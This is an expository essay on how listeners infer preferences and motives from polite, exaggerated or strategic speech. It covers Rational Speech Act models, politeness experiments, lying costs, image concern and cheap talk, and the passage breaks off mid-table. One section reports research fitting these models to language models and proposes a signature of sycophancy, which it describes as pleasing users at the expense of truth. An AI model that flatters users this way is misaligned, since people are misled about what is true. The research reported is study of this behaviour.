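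Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What*, apply the pragmatic approach to shopping conversations, using language models that can also process images. A shopper might agree that a pair of blue jeans is the right size and then ask, "Any other options?" without ever saying that she dislikes the jeans. For each item in view, the system uses a fine-tuned model to estimate how likely she would be to say this if she wanted the item and if she did not, then ranks the items by the ratio of the two probabilities. On one benchmark, the full system put the right item first 38.75% of the time, compared with 31.88% without this step. On a second, the figures were 39.41% and 33.96%.

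This method eases the problem of the choice set because a language model already assigns probabilities to everything the shopper might have said, so nobody has to list the alternatives. The speaker model is then whatever the language model has learned about how shoppers talk, which is harder to inspect than a list. Another language model first reduces each remark to an intention and the product details mentioned, such as a request for other trousers in the same size. This step discards the exact wording, including the hesitations and softening phrases that people use when they are trying not to offend.

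## Speakers who also want to be kind, liked or persuasive

The basic Rational Speech Act model can't explain why a hungry guest would turn down more food, because its speaker wants only to be understood. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler, et al., 2020) adds other aims to the speaker's utility. The paper studies feedback, in which one person says how much they liked something and the other hopes for a particular answer. For example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann's private opinion is a rating from zero to three hearts.

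In its simplest form, the model has Ann weigh information against Bob's feelings:

$$U(u;s,\phi) = \phi\,\ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(s \mid u)}[V(s)] - C(u)$$

The first term comes from the basic model and is higher for words that lead a literal listener to Ann's true opinion $s$. The second, *social utility*, is the average value to Bob of what he would believe after hearing her, where $V(s)$ is the number of hearts. The weight $\phi$ runs from 0 (only kindness matters) to 1 (only information matters), and $C(u)$ is again the cost of the utterance. Social utility doesn't depend on what Ann thinks, so "amazing" has the same social utility for every poem.

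Adding a social term alone would not explain the polite guest's answer. A strictly false "no" scores minus infinity on the first term, and no finite amount of kindness can outweigh that. Yoon and colleagues therefore gave words graded meanings, based on 51 people's judgments of which ratings each phrase fits. With graded meanings, "good" fits a weak poem poorly, but a speaker may still use it to be kind.

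For example, suppose a poem deserves either no hearts or three, and a literal listener gives three hearts a probability of 0.9 after "good" and 0.1 after "bad". The poem actually deserves none. With $\alpha = 1$ and equal costs, the probability that a speaker calls it "good" is 0.22 if $\phi = 0.8$ and 0.81 if $\phi = 0.2$.

### Wanting to seem honest and kind

If Bob knows that people soften their opinions, he has to work out both what Ann thought and how kind she was being:

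$$P_{L_1}(s, \phi \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \phi)\, P(s)\, P(\phi)$$

If Ann says "It was terrible", the poem was probably terrible and she is probably candid, because kindness can't explain the remark. "It was amazing" is harder to interpret, because she may have loved the poem or may care so much about the poet's feelings that she would have praised any poem.

Since Bob draws conclusions about Ann's motives, she can choose her words to influence them. Yoon and colleagues call this third aim *self-presentation*. The full model is

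$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_{L_1}(s \mid u)}[V(s)] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid u) - C(u)$$

Here $\phi$ is the mix of candour and kindness that Ann wants Bob to see in her, and the three $\omega$ weights measure how much she cares about each aim. She gushes if she wants to seem kind. If she wants to seem honest, she is harsher than honesty requires, because harsh words can't be mistaken for kindness. Yoon and colleagues speculate that a group whose members all want to look honest could become more and more critical. Only a speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind prefers "it wasn't terrible", which is longer and vaguer than "it was bad" but lets her hint at a low opinion while showing some concern for Bob.

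### Testing the three aims

The researchers tested the model in a preregistered online experiment with 202 people in the United States. Each participant read 12 scenarios covering all four ratings and three goals: to give accurate feedback, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. They then chose what the speaker would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The instructions did not mention self-presentation.

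As predicted, participants chose negated phrases such as "it wasn't terrible" more often for bad performances when the speaker had both goals. The researchers also used Bayes factors to compare the full model with versions that left out one or two aims. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two models and penalizes a model flexible enough to fit almost anything. A negative number in the last column favours the full model.

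| Aims in the speaker's utility | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Information, kindness and self-presentation | 0.97 | – |
| Information and self-presentation | 0.96 | −11.14 |
| Information and kindness | 0.92 | −25.06 |
| Information only | 0.83 | −274.89 |
| Kindness and self-presentation | 0.23 | −864 |
| Self-presentation only | 0.23 | −873.83 |
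| Kindness only | 0.22 | −885.52 |

By this measure, the full model explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than the next best. Only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when a speaker with both goals described a zero-heart performance. Self-presentation had the largest fitted weight under all three goals. Even when the speaker's goal was to give accurate feedback, the weights were 0.62 for self-presentation, 0.36 for information and 0.02 for kindness.

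These weights depend on which aims the model includes, so they shouldn't be taken as measurements of people's motives. When the researchers left kindness out of the model, the weight on information for speakers with both goals rose from 0.36 to 0.64, although the participants' choices were the same. The participants were also choosing words for an imaginary person whose goal they had been given, so the experiment shows what people think a tactful speaker would say. That is useful for modelling listeners but is less direct evidence about speakers.

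Some earlier theories held that people speak indirectly so that they can deny having meant something (*plausible deniability*). Yoon and colleagues reply that people are polite even to friends with whom they have no conflict, and perhaps more polite than they are to others. They accept that deniability probably matters more where interests conflict. An employee who tells her manager that a new policy "isn't the worst idea" may want both to spare his feelings and to be able to deny having criticized it.

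The menu of eight phrases also exaggerates the importance of negation. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave similar scenarios to people and language models and let them answer in their own words. Of 1,248 responses, 527 described the performance with an adjective, as the earlier experiment had required, and only 35 of those used a negation. Speakers have many other ways to be tactful, such as praising one detail or following a compliment with a suggestion.

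### Language models as polite speakers

Zhao and Hawkins also gave language models the original multiple-choice task. The rank correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models, like people, generally preferred "it wasn't terrible" when a speaker with both goals described a very poor performance. But they tended to pick the same phrase every time, while people's choices varied, and they sometimes softened criticism even when the speaker's only goal was to be accurate. In the free-response task, human judges preferred the models' answers to people's in 66% of comparisons. The models still hedged when giving positive feedback, though, while people became warmer and more direct.

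This matters for a learner that uses a language model as its speaker model. If the probabilities the language model assigns reflect how it talks, the learner will treat hedged praise as normal from someone who is pleased. When a person hedges their praise, it is more likely to be a sign of disappointment.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the polite-speech model to the choices of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Language models that reasoned before answering chose phrases that projected more concern for being informative, with $\phi$ about 0.2 higher than for those that did not. Prompts that set a goal shifted the fitted values in the expected direction, but more than the same goals shift the values fitted to people's choices.

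When the researchers prompted models to act as an assistant that makes someone feel good rather than informing them, the fitted $\phi$ was low, the weight on self-presentation was high, and the weights on information and actual kindness were low. The researchers had proposed this pattern as a signature of *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth, but they have yet to check it on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic. As with people, the weights only summarize which phrases a model picks, so they don't show that it is motivated to look kind.

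The researchers separately tracked two smaller open models while training them on preference data. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. Newer models have replaced the commercial ones in both studies, so the specific figures are dated.

### Why weak praise can count against the thing praised

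A kind speaker steers the listener towards whatever belief would please him. A persuasive speaker steers him towards one particular belief, whether he would like it or not. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, gave such a speaker the utility

$$U(u; s, s^*) = \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + \beta\, \ln P_{L_0}(s^* \mid u)$$

where $s$ is the truth and $s^*$ is what the speaker wants the listener to believe. The bias weight $\beta$ measures how strongly she wants this. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in reward-rational choice.) At $\beta = 0$, she is the informative speaker of the basic model.

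A listener who knows about the bias may believe a conclusion less after hearing a weak argument for it. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. Suppose a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence. The testimony makes guilt slightly more likely on its own, but if the defendant were guilty, the prosecutor would probably have found stronger evidence and would certainly have used it. A weak case is therefore more likely if the defendant is innocent, and the juror may end up less convinced of guilt than before.

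Barnett and colleagues tested the explanation with a game they called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant earns money if the judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other if it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this raises the expected average from 5 inches to 5.2. But if he always shows the longest stick, the other four must be between 1 and 6 inches. They would then average about 3.5 inches, which lowers the expected average of all five to 4. By the same arithmetic, any stick shorter than about 7.7 inches would count against him.

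Participants first said which stick they thought each contestant would show from an example set, then acted as the judge. Of the 723 people in the analysis, 485 (67%) expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. In this group, a stick only an inch from the midpoint moved the average judgment away from the contestant's claim, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 meant undecided. The other 238 participants averaged 50.1, so the weak evidence had essentially no effect on them. One judge from the first group explained, "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". An earlier sample of 708 people showed the same pattern.

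The rival explanation is that people set a minimum standard for an argument and count anything below it as evidence against the claim. That could also produce the effect, but it doesn't explain why the effect would depend on what someone expects of the speaker. Barnett and colleagues compared the models using a score that penalized complexity, where lower is better. Their best model scored −16.4 and the best rival −13.3, but each score had a standard error of about 9, so I put more weight on the difference between the two groups of participants. That difference is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign people their expectations. The groups did about equally well on checks of attention and consistency, which makes it less likely that one group wasn't trying.

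### What "it's fine" tells a listener

The same reasoning can apply to lukewarm preference statements, although the Stick Contest didn't test it on them. Suppose a host knows a guest who likes to praise food. If he loves a dish, he says "it's fine" with probability 0.1, because he would normally say something warmer. If he doesn't love it, he says "it's fine" with probability 0.25. If the host initially thinks there is an even chance that he loved the dish, she should lower her estimate to 0.29 when she hears "it's fine". A more reserved guest might say "it's fine" with probability 0.6 about food he loves and 0.3 about food he doesn't. Starting from the same even chance, the host should then raise her estimate to 0.67. A learner that treats the phrase as mild approval from everyone would be wrong about the first guest.

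Two conditions from the experiment need more care here. First, the contestants had to show real sticks, so they could not pretend to have a long one, but a guest can say "I loved it" about a stew he disliked. His "it's fine" counts against the stew only if he is more willing to say something warmer when it is true than when it is false. Second, Barnett and colleagues note that faint praise suggests a low opinion only when the speaker would be expected to know of something better to mention. If a guest who hasn't tried the stew says "The bread is nice," the host learns nothing about the stew.

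### Learning the preference and the motive together

In these examples, the host already knew what kind of speaker he was. Usually, she has to learn this from the same statements she uses to learn his tastes. His *choices* can help, because she can compare them with what he says.

Suppose a guest is equally likely to have enjoyed a dish a lot or a little and, independently, equally likely to be candid or kind. If he enjoyed it a lot, he says "Loved it" with probability 0.9, whether he is candid or kind. If he enjoyed it only a little, he says "Loved it" with probability 0.1 when candid and 0.7 when kind.

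| Enjoyment | Motive | Prior probability | Probability of "Loved it" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Candid | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| High | Kind | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Low | Candid | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Low | Kind | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |

The products add up to 0.65. The two rows with high enjoyment contribute 0.45, so after hearing "Loved it" the host should give high enjoyment a probability of 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69. She should also raise the probability that the guest is kind from 0.5 to 0.62, since kind guests praise more often.

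Over the following weeks, the guest passes over that dish whenever he serves himself, and the host concludes that he didn't enjoy it. Only the last two rows remain possible, and the probability that he is kind becomes 0.175 / 0.2 = 0.88. The probability that he would say "Loved it" about a dish he didn't enjoy is now 0.88 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.63. If he then says "Loved it" about a new dish, the probability that he enjoyed it a lot is therefore only 0.59, though he used the same words as before.

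Criticism has the opposite effect. If he had not said "Loved it" about the first dish, the probability that he was kind would have fallen to 0.29, and his later praise for another dish would have raised the probability of high enjoyment to 0.77.

Choices are also imperfect evidence. A guest may skip a dish he loves because he had it yesterday. Suppose guests pass over a dish they love 30% of the time and one they don't love 90% of the time. After seeing him pass over the first dish once, the host should put the probability that he loved it at 0.43 and the probability that he is kind at 0.71. If he then says "Loved it" about a new dish, she should put the probability that he did at 0.63. The calculation also assumes that he is equally kind about every dish, and it requires the host to estimate the probabilities it uses. From praise alone, she may be unable to tell a kind guest from one who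 is easily pleased.

There is some evidence that people reason like this. *Talking with tact* presented an earlier version of the polite-speech model, with information and kindness but no self-presentation, and tested it on people's inferences. According to Scontras and colleagues, the model recovers a speaker's likely goals from the words and the true state, and the likely state from the words and the goals. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on whether language models are wary of biased advice, cites 2025 work by Oktar and colleagues, which found that an extended Rational Speech Act model best described how people adjust for an adviser's incentives.

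### Where the reasoning stops

These models give the speaker several aims but leave the listener's fixed. In the polite-speech model, Bob always prefers to believe his poem deserves more hearts, and he interprets Ann's words as accurately as he can. A cook testing a recipe for a restaurant may prefer criticism now to losing customers later, so telling her the truth would be kind. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a social utility that includes future consequences could cover such cases. A host may also ask "Did you like it?" because she wants a compliment, and a guest who realizes this will respond to that wish instead of the literal question.

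The speaker also expects the listener to allow for only some of her motives. Ann expects Bob to take her kindness into account, but she assumes he thinks she cares only about information and kindness, so he won't consider that she may have said "it wasn't terrible" to look considerate. A learner that reasons like this Bob would therefore misjudge her motives just as she intends. Yoon and colleagues could have added a listener who recognizes this motive, but they think people reason that far only in very special relationships.

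Barnett and colleagues tried one more level, with a speaker who is penalized for seeming biased and so may hold back her strongest evidence. This slightly improved the fit, from −16.4 to −18.3. It also matches some participants' explanations for their choice of stick, such as "show some variation to gain trust". If speakers do hold back strong evidence, a listener who treats weak evidence as a sign of a weak case will misjudge them. Listeners may be poorly prepared for such tactics. *Under the Influence* cites Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that people fail to guard against speakers who exploit the listener's reasoning.

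Suppose guests learn that hosts discount "Loved it" and begin to say "best I've ever had" instead. Hosts will then discount that too, and a guest who merely says "Loved it" will start to sound unenthusiastic. A model that adds one level of reasoning at a time captures only the first steps of this process. Finding where it settles requires solving for an equilibrium, in which the guests' words and the hosts' interpretations are each the best response to the other.

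## What public statements reveal when reputation is at stake

If false praise carries no penalty and every guest wants the host to think he loved the meal, they will all say "best I've ever had" and the host will learn nothing. Economists call statements *cheap talk* when making them carries no direct penalty and binds no one. In practice, hosts do learn something from praise, partly because most people dislike saying things that are far from true. A *lying cost* is the moral or practical loss a speaker bears for departing from the truth, such as a bad conscience or being served a disliked dish again.

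*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models speakers who want a listener to think highly of them but bear a cost for misrepresenting themselves. Nearly all of them claim more than they would if the listener already knew the truth. The listener expects this and discounts what she hears, but she can't always recover the truth, because some speakers near the top make the same claim however high the cost of lying is. For example, if every guest rating a stay on a five-star scale adds a star where he can, the host knows that four stars means three, but she can't tell whether a guest who gives five thinks the stay deserved four or five.

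Some experimental evidence supports lying costs. In a laboratory game, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders communicate through free messages, by burning money, or both. Senders preferred the free messages. Communication through these messages tended to break down only when the senders' interests moved further from the receiver's, and senders with good news then began burning money to make their messages credible. A model based on Kartik's lying costs fitted their behaviour best.

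### When everyone exaggerates alike

Suppose residents at a public meeting say how much they want a new park, and wanting it makes a good impression. A resident's private preference, $t$, has a mean of 0 across the town and a variance of 1. She chooses her report, $r$, to maximize

$$-\frac{(r-t)^2}{2} + k\,\hat{t}(r)$$

The first term is the lying cost, which grows with the square of the exaggeration. In the second term, $\hat{t}(r)$ is the audience's estimate of her preference after hearing her report, and $k$ is her *image concern*, the weight she gives to what the audience thinks of her.

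Suppose first that $k = 1$ for everyone. If each extra unit of reported enthusiasm raises the audience's estimate by one unit, a resident gains 1 per extra unit. She also loses $r - t$ per extra unit when she exaggerates slightly more, so she stops when $r - t = 1$ and reports $r = t + 1$. The audience knows this, so it subtracts 1 from every report and recovers $t$ exactly. Because it always subtracts the same amount, an extra unit does raise its estimate by one, as she assumed.

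Exaggerating doesn't help the residents, because each incurs a lying cost of 0.5 and the audience still correctly infers how much she wants the park. But a resident who honestly reported $t$ would seem to have a preference of $t - 1$. She would save 0.5 in lying costs but lose 1 in esteem, so she exaggerates like the others.

### When some people care more about their image

Now suppose that image concern varies from person to person, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and is unrelated to how much someone wants the park. A high report may come from a keen resident who cares little about her image or from a lukewarm one who cares a lot about hers. The audience can't tell them apart, so it gives each report less weight.

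Let $s$ be the amount by which the audience raises its estimate for each extra unit of $r$. A resident now gains only $ks$ from an extra unit, so she reports $r = t + ks$. The reports have a variance of $1 + s^2$, of which 1 comes from real differences in preference and $s^2$ from differences in image concern. The best straight-line estimate weights a report by the share of its variance that comes from preferences:

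$$s = \frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

The solution is $s \approx 0.68$. The audience's mean squared error, the average squared gap between its estimate and the true preference, is $1 - s$, or about 0.32. The error would be 1 if the audience ignored the meeting and assumed everyone had the average preference. The audience therefore still learns a good deal from the meeting, but it can no longer recover each resident's preference.

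A literal audience does much worse. If it takes reports at face value and the residents know this, an extra unit again raises its estimate by one, so a resident reports $r = t + k$. The error is the average of $k^2$, which is 2. The audience would have done better to stay at home. Nor is it enough to subtract the average exaggeration. An audience that took 1 off every report and otherwise believed it would have an error of 1, the same as if it had not listened. It also has to give less weight to differences between reports. (If it could commit in advance to a still heavier discount, it would do slightly better than 0.32.)

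The same calculation for other values of image concern gives these results:

| Image concern | Average exaggeration | Error of an audience that understands the speakers | Error of a literal audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean 1, variance 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| Mean 1, variance 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Mean 1, variance 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mean 5, variance 1 | 3.41 | 0.32 | 26 |

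Across the first four rows, residents exaggerate less and less because the audience gives them less credit for it, yet the audience also learns less and less. In the last row, they exaggerate five times as much as in the third, but an audience that understands them learns just as much. Variation in image concern, rather than exaggeration itself, reduces what the audience learns here.

This conclusion depends on the reports having no upper limit. On a five-star scale, even equally image-conscious guests would reach the maximum rating. It also depends on the audience knowing how image concern varies across the town, which a real audience would have to learn.

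### Conformity and the honest adviser

At the park meeting, more enthusiasm always earns more esteem, but sometimes people would rather seem normal. *Political Correctness and Elite Prestige* (Hauk and Ortega, 2022) summarizes a 1994 model by Bernheim of such cases. If people cannot see each other's preferences and care enough about status, those with quite different preferences may all make the same choice to avoid seeming to have unusual tastes. If residents at the meeting wanted to seem normal, those who mildly favour the park and those who mildly oppose it might all say they could live with a small one, and even a listener who understood them perfectly couldn't tell who favoured it.

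Information can also be lost when lying carries no direct penalty and the speaker shares the listener's goals. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor remedy for racism. The policymaker would take that advice seriously, but because a racist would also oppose the policy, he would think it more likely that she is one. If she cares enough about being thought racist, she will recommend the policy. He then has no reason to believe such a recommendation, even from an adviser who means it, so he learns nothing about the policy from her whichever view she holds.

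Morris uses a model with two rounds of advice to show why an adviser who cares only about good policy might still be unwilling to accept a worse reputation. In the second round, she no longer has a reason to protect her reputation, so an unbiased adviser tells the truth while a biased one always says "yes". Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right beforehand and that an adviser's information is correct 80% of the time. If the policymaker is 90% sure that she is unbiased, he believes after hearing "yes" that it is right with probability 0.75, compared with 0.60 if he is only 50% sure. An adviser who wants him to listen in the second round therefore has a reason to protect her reputation in the first.

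An unbiased adviser can protect her reputation by avoiding the answer that a biased adviser would give. In any first round where advice carries information, saying "yes" damages her reputation even if she later turns out to be right, because biased advisers say it more often. So she says "no" more often than her information warrants. This makes a "yes" even more suspicious, so biased advisers have less reason to say it. If the second round matters enough to the unbiased adviser, the policymaker learns nothing from either kind of adviser's answer.

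Morris finds that reputation has benefits as well as harms. It makes biased advisers give less biased advice, and it can help the policymaker learn whom to trust. Any of these effects can outweigh the others. Morris also distinguishes the loss of information from a harmless case in which speakers switch to safer words and listeners still work out what they mean. This case resembles the park meeting where everyone has the same image concern.

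### What students said when others could see their answers

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, tested experimentally on two university campuses whether image concern deprives listeners of information. In the model, which is much like the park example, a student weighs the downside of misstating her opinion against the esteem she gains from what her audience infers. The pressure on her depends on how sensitive the topic is and how much of the audience will learn what she said. Everyone tells the truth until the pressure passes a certain level, after which some people misreport, always toward the more accepted view.

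Braghieri distinguishes two ways that public statements can lose information. In *pooling*, people with different opinions give the same respectable answer, as in Bernheim's model. In *scrambling*, listeners cannot tell a candid person from an image-conscious one who privately disagrees with her, as at the park meeting with varied image concern. Only scrambling requires people to differ in image concern. Braghieri also shows that misreporting can add information if people already use the same words differently, because the two distortions may partly cancel. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether public statements are less informative than private ones.

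The experiment ran in three waves, at Santa Barbara in 2019 and 2022 and at San Diego in 2023, and the final analysis included 1,699 students. Students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 10. In each wave, ten statements were sensitive, such as "The U.S. government should provide reparations for slavery", and others were bland, such as one about abolishing the penny. Many of the sensitive statements were preference statements because they concerned what students wanted the university or the government to do.

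Students were randomly assigned to a public or private treatment. In the public treatment, they read that about 200 other students at their university would see their individual answers and that the laboratory's system already had their names. At San Diego, the next screen showed the student's first and last name. In the private treatment, they read that other students would see only combined results and that nobody, including the research team, would link their answers to their identities.

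Across the three waves, students in the public treatment gave answers about 0.13 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. Braghieri's 2021 draft, which used only the first wave, reported a shift of 0.24. The three-wave estimate is small and not very precise. Leaving out any one sensitive statement keeps the shift between 0.12 and 0.14, but the p-value ranges from 0.04 to 0.07. Among the statements used in all three waves, the largest change was a third of a point on the 11-point scale, for whether racial microaggressions were an important problem on campus. Answers to the bland statements barely changed.

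Independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary of the study from Braghieri's university. One possible reason is that Democrats had less room to move, since they were already closer to the accepted end of the scale. On reparations, for example, they averaged 6.9 in private, compared with 4.9 for everyone else. But Braghieri found that the gap between the groups' shifts was no larger on statements where more Democrats had reached the end of the scale, so lack of room is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

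### How much information the audience lost

Because Braghieri couldn't observe students' private opinions directly, even in the private treatment, he tested how well their answers predicted other facts that should be related to those opinions. One was whether a student called herself a Democrat. Another was how much of a $100 prize she would give, if she won it, to Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for transgender women's inclusion in women's sports. The San Diego students made this choice before they saw either set of instructions. One randomly selected student received the prize, and the researchers carried out her decision.

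He then built a separate statistical predictor for each treatment. Each score below is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen Democrat above a randomly chosen non-Democrat, or a donor above a non-donor. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Prediction | Private answers | Public answers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat or not, from the sensitive answers | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Donor or not, from the answer about transgender athletes | 0.83 | 0.73 |
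| Democrat or not, from the bland answers | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Both declines on sensitive topics were statistically significant, but the small rise on bland topics was not. The predictor for public answers was trained on public answers, so it had already corrected for any shift that all students shared. A sophisticated listener therefore cannot undo the remaining loss. According to Orlando, this loss is 30 to 50 percent of the information in private answers. Information here means *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty, which was 0.14 bits for the polite dinner guest. The 2021 draft gave a range of 25 to 50 percent.

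The average answer thus shifted only slightly, but much information was lost, as can happen when image concern varies. The draft also contains a more direct sign of scrambling, since Braghieri could closely reproduce the distribution of public answers by taking the private ones and adding random noise of the kind his model allows.

These figures come from students at two liberal campuses answering questions about contested political issues. The private answers are also an imperfect measure of what the students believe. If some students doubted the promise of anonymity, the experiment understates how much they hold back in public.

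### What other students made of the answers

An audience can miss information that a statement contains. To see what students would infer, Braghieri asked 656 others at San Diego to forecast the results. More accurate forecasts gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

The forecasters first guessed how many Democrats, and how many independents and Republicans, had agreed that illegal immigrants should be deported. At this stage, each forecaster saw either the private or the public instructions and did not know that another version existed. This tested whether students would think of image concern without prompting. According to Orlando, they mostly did not, and took their peers' public statements as authentic.

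The forecasters then learned about both treatments. For each statement, they saw the full spread of public answers and estimated the average private answer. Braghieri reports that they now systematically overestimated how much image concern had distorted the public answers, the opposite of their earlier mistake. Students who did an earlier version of the task in 2020 didn't overestimate the distortion, probably because they had first seen two examples of how public answers compared with private ones. People who know that public answers are distorted may still need to see some private answers to learn by how much.

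The 2020 forecasters were poor at identifying who had shaded their answers. According to the draft, most did not identify political leaning as the main dividing line, and the most common guess, that white students and men had shifted more than others, was wrong. They also greatly overestimated how much agreeing with certain statements in public revealed about a student's politics. They were like someone at the park meeting who has a fair idea of the average exaggeration but doesn't know whose reports to discount.

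Listeners did better in another study. In two online experiments, *Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* tested how well observers could infer the spread of private opinions in a group of potential speakers. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, observers were most accurate when the social incentives were strongest. They allowed for self-censorship and socially desirable answers better than for other sources of distortion. Listeners may correct for pressure when it is obvious, which would explain the results of both studies, since Braghieri's first question did nothing to draw attention to it.

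### What a policymaker loses

A town council deciding how large a park to build only needs to know how much the town as a whole wants it, not which residents do. At a large meeting, differences in how much individuals care about their image cancel out, so the average report equals the average preference plus an average exaggeration. A council that knows the average exaggeration can subtract it. But the council may not know how much the town as a whole cares about appearances. If reports are higher than last year, people may want the park more, or parks may have become fashionable.

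Ali and Bénabou (2020) study a policymaker who wants people to contribute to a public good. If she makes contributions more visible, people who care about esteem will give more. But she is unsure how much people value the good and how much they care about esteem, so the more visible contributions are, the less she can learn from them about what people value. Braghieri credits the paper with showing that differences in how much people care about their image reduce information even when the scale has no upper limit.

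For example, suppose the council asks for pledges of money towards the park. Its uncertainty about the town's average preference has a variance of 1. Publishing donors' names raises the average pledge by an amount that depends on how much the town cares about esteem. The council expects this amount to be 1, with a variance of 0.25. It can also publish the names more prominently, which doubles the amount, whatever it is.

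| Publicity | Expected increase in the average pledge | Council's error about the average preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Names published | 1 | 0.2 |
| Names published prominently | 2 | 0.5 |

Doubling the effect of publicity doubles the expected extra money but makes the error two and a half times as large. If the council uses its estimate to decide how much public money to add, it may build a large park that few people wanted. Asking more residents doesn't reduce the error, because it comes from uncertainty about something they all share. Publicity is therefore most useful when the policymaker already knows what the good is worth and only needs people to pay for it.

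### How a false consensus holds and then breaks

Outside pressure on a speaker often comes from what other people say. If nobody at the meeting opposes the park, the first person to do so will stand out, and each opponent who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next to speak. The economist Timur Kuran, whose work on this goes back to 1987, uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his account, falsified preferences sustain themselves because each person sees only what others say in public, so she seems to herself to be nearly alone. Because people depend on each other's statements in this way, the pattern can also collapse suddenly. If a few people speak out, they make it safer for others who needed only a little company, and those people then embolden the more cautious.

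Hauk and Ortega give a simple model of the bandwagon that keeps people quiet. Dissenters, whose views lie outside the range that society accepts, either say what they think or voice the nearest accepted view. Speaking truthfully is worth

$$v - \alpha\mu$$

where $v$ is the value of being truthful, $\mu$ is the share of dissenters who hide their views and $\alpha$ is the strength of peer pressure. Hiding costs a dissenter the distance between her view and the nearest accepted one, so it is hardest for those with the most extreme views.

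Suppose that $v = 1$ and that the dissenters' distances are spread evenly from 0 to 2. With $\alpha = 3.1$, speaking out when everyone else hides is worth 1 − 3.1 = −2.1. Hiding is worth −2 to the most extreme dissenter and more to the others, so nobody speaks. If all the dissenters spoke, speaking would be worth 1 to each of them and nobody would want to hide. The same people with the same views could therefore be unanimous in public or openly divided, depending on what each expects of the others.

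If peer pressure now falls by about 6%, to 2.9, speaking out alone is worth −1.9, so the 5% of dissenters whose distance is greater than 1.9 prefer to speak. With 95% still hiding, speaking is worth about −1.76, and the share who speak rises to 12%. If people keep responding to what they have just heard, the share rises to 23%, 38%, 60%, 92% and finally 100%, although nobody's private preference has changed.

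Before the drop, the dissenters are equally silent whether $\alpha$ is 3.1 or 10, so public statements do not reveal how close the consensus is to breaking. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

Hauk and Ortega also point out that greater tolerance might lead fewer people overall to speak their minds. Suppose society begins to accept some views that it used to reject, so that the most extreme dissenter is now 1.5 from the nearest accepted view instead of 2. With $\alpha = 2.9$, speaking out alone still gives her a payoff of −1.9, but hiding now gives her −1.5 instead of −2. It is then possible again for all the remaining dissenters to hide their views, and they may do so if they all come to expect silence from one another.

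In a fuller version of the model, accepted views gain prestige from the good behaviour of an elite that represents them. This gives dissenters another reason to hide their views. Their silence adds to the elite's prestige, which makes it easier for corrupt members to escape detection. Hauk and Ortega compare the model with a 2016 survey of Americans. People who thought elites were self-interested were more likely to see political correctness as a problem, as the model predicts, but this correlation has many other possible explanations.

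There is better evidence that some of these silences persist because of what people believe others think. Braghieri describes an experiment by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) in Saudi Arabia, where young men underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. When the researchers told a randomly chosen group the true level of support, the married men in that group became more willing to let their wives join the labour force.

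## Statements made to influence a decision or a learning system

The residents at the park meeting exaggerated to look good to their neighbours. Someone who doesn't care what the neighbours think may still misstate what she wants if the council is about to act on it. Suppose the council must also decide how big a playing field to put in the park, and only the secretary of the football club knows how much space the club could use. Let $t$ be the size that best balances the club's needs against the expense, on a scale from 0 (no field) to 1 (the whole site). The council thinks every value of $t$ is equally likely and wants to build a field of size $t$. The club pays nothing, so the secretary wants $t + 0.05$. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the field's size and the size it wants.

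At the meeting, the lying cost limited exaggeration, so an audience that understood the speakers could subtract it. The secretary's request is cheap talk, so no such cost limits her exaggeration. If the council subtracts 0.05 from her figure, she will add 0.1, and if it subtracts 0.1, she will add 0.15, so the council can't trust any exact figure she gives.

### Why a vague request can be credible

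Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can still convey something, provided that she speaks in broad categories. In this example, at most three distinct messages survive:

| Message | Sizes for which she sends it | Field the council builds |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 0.07 |
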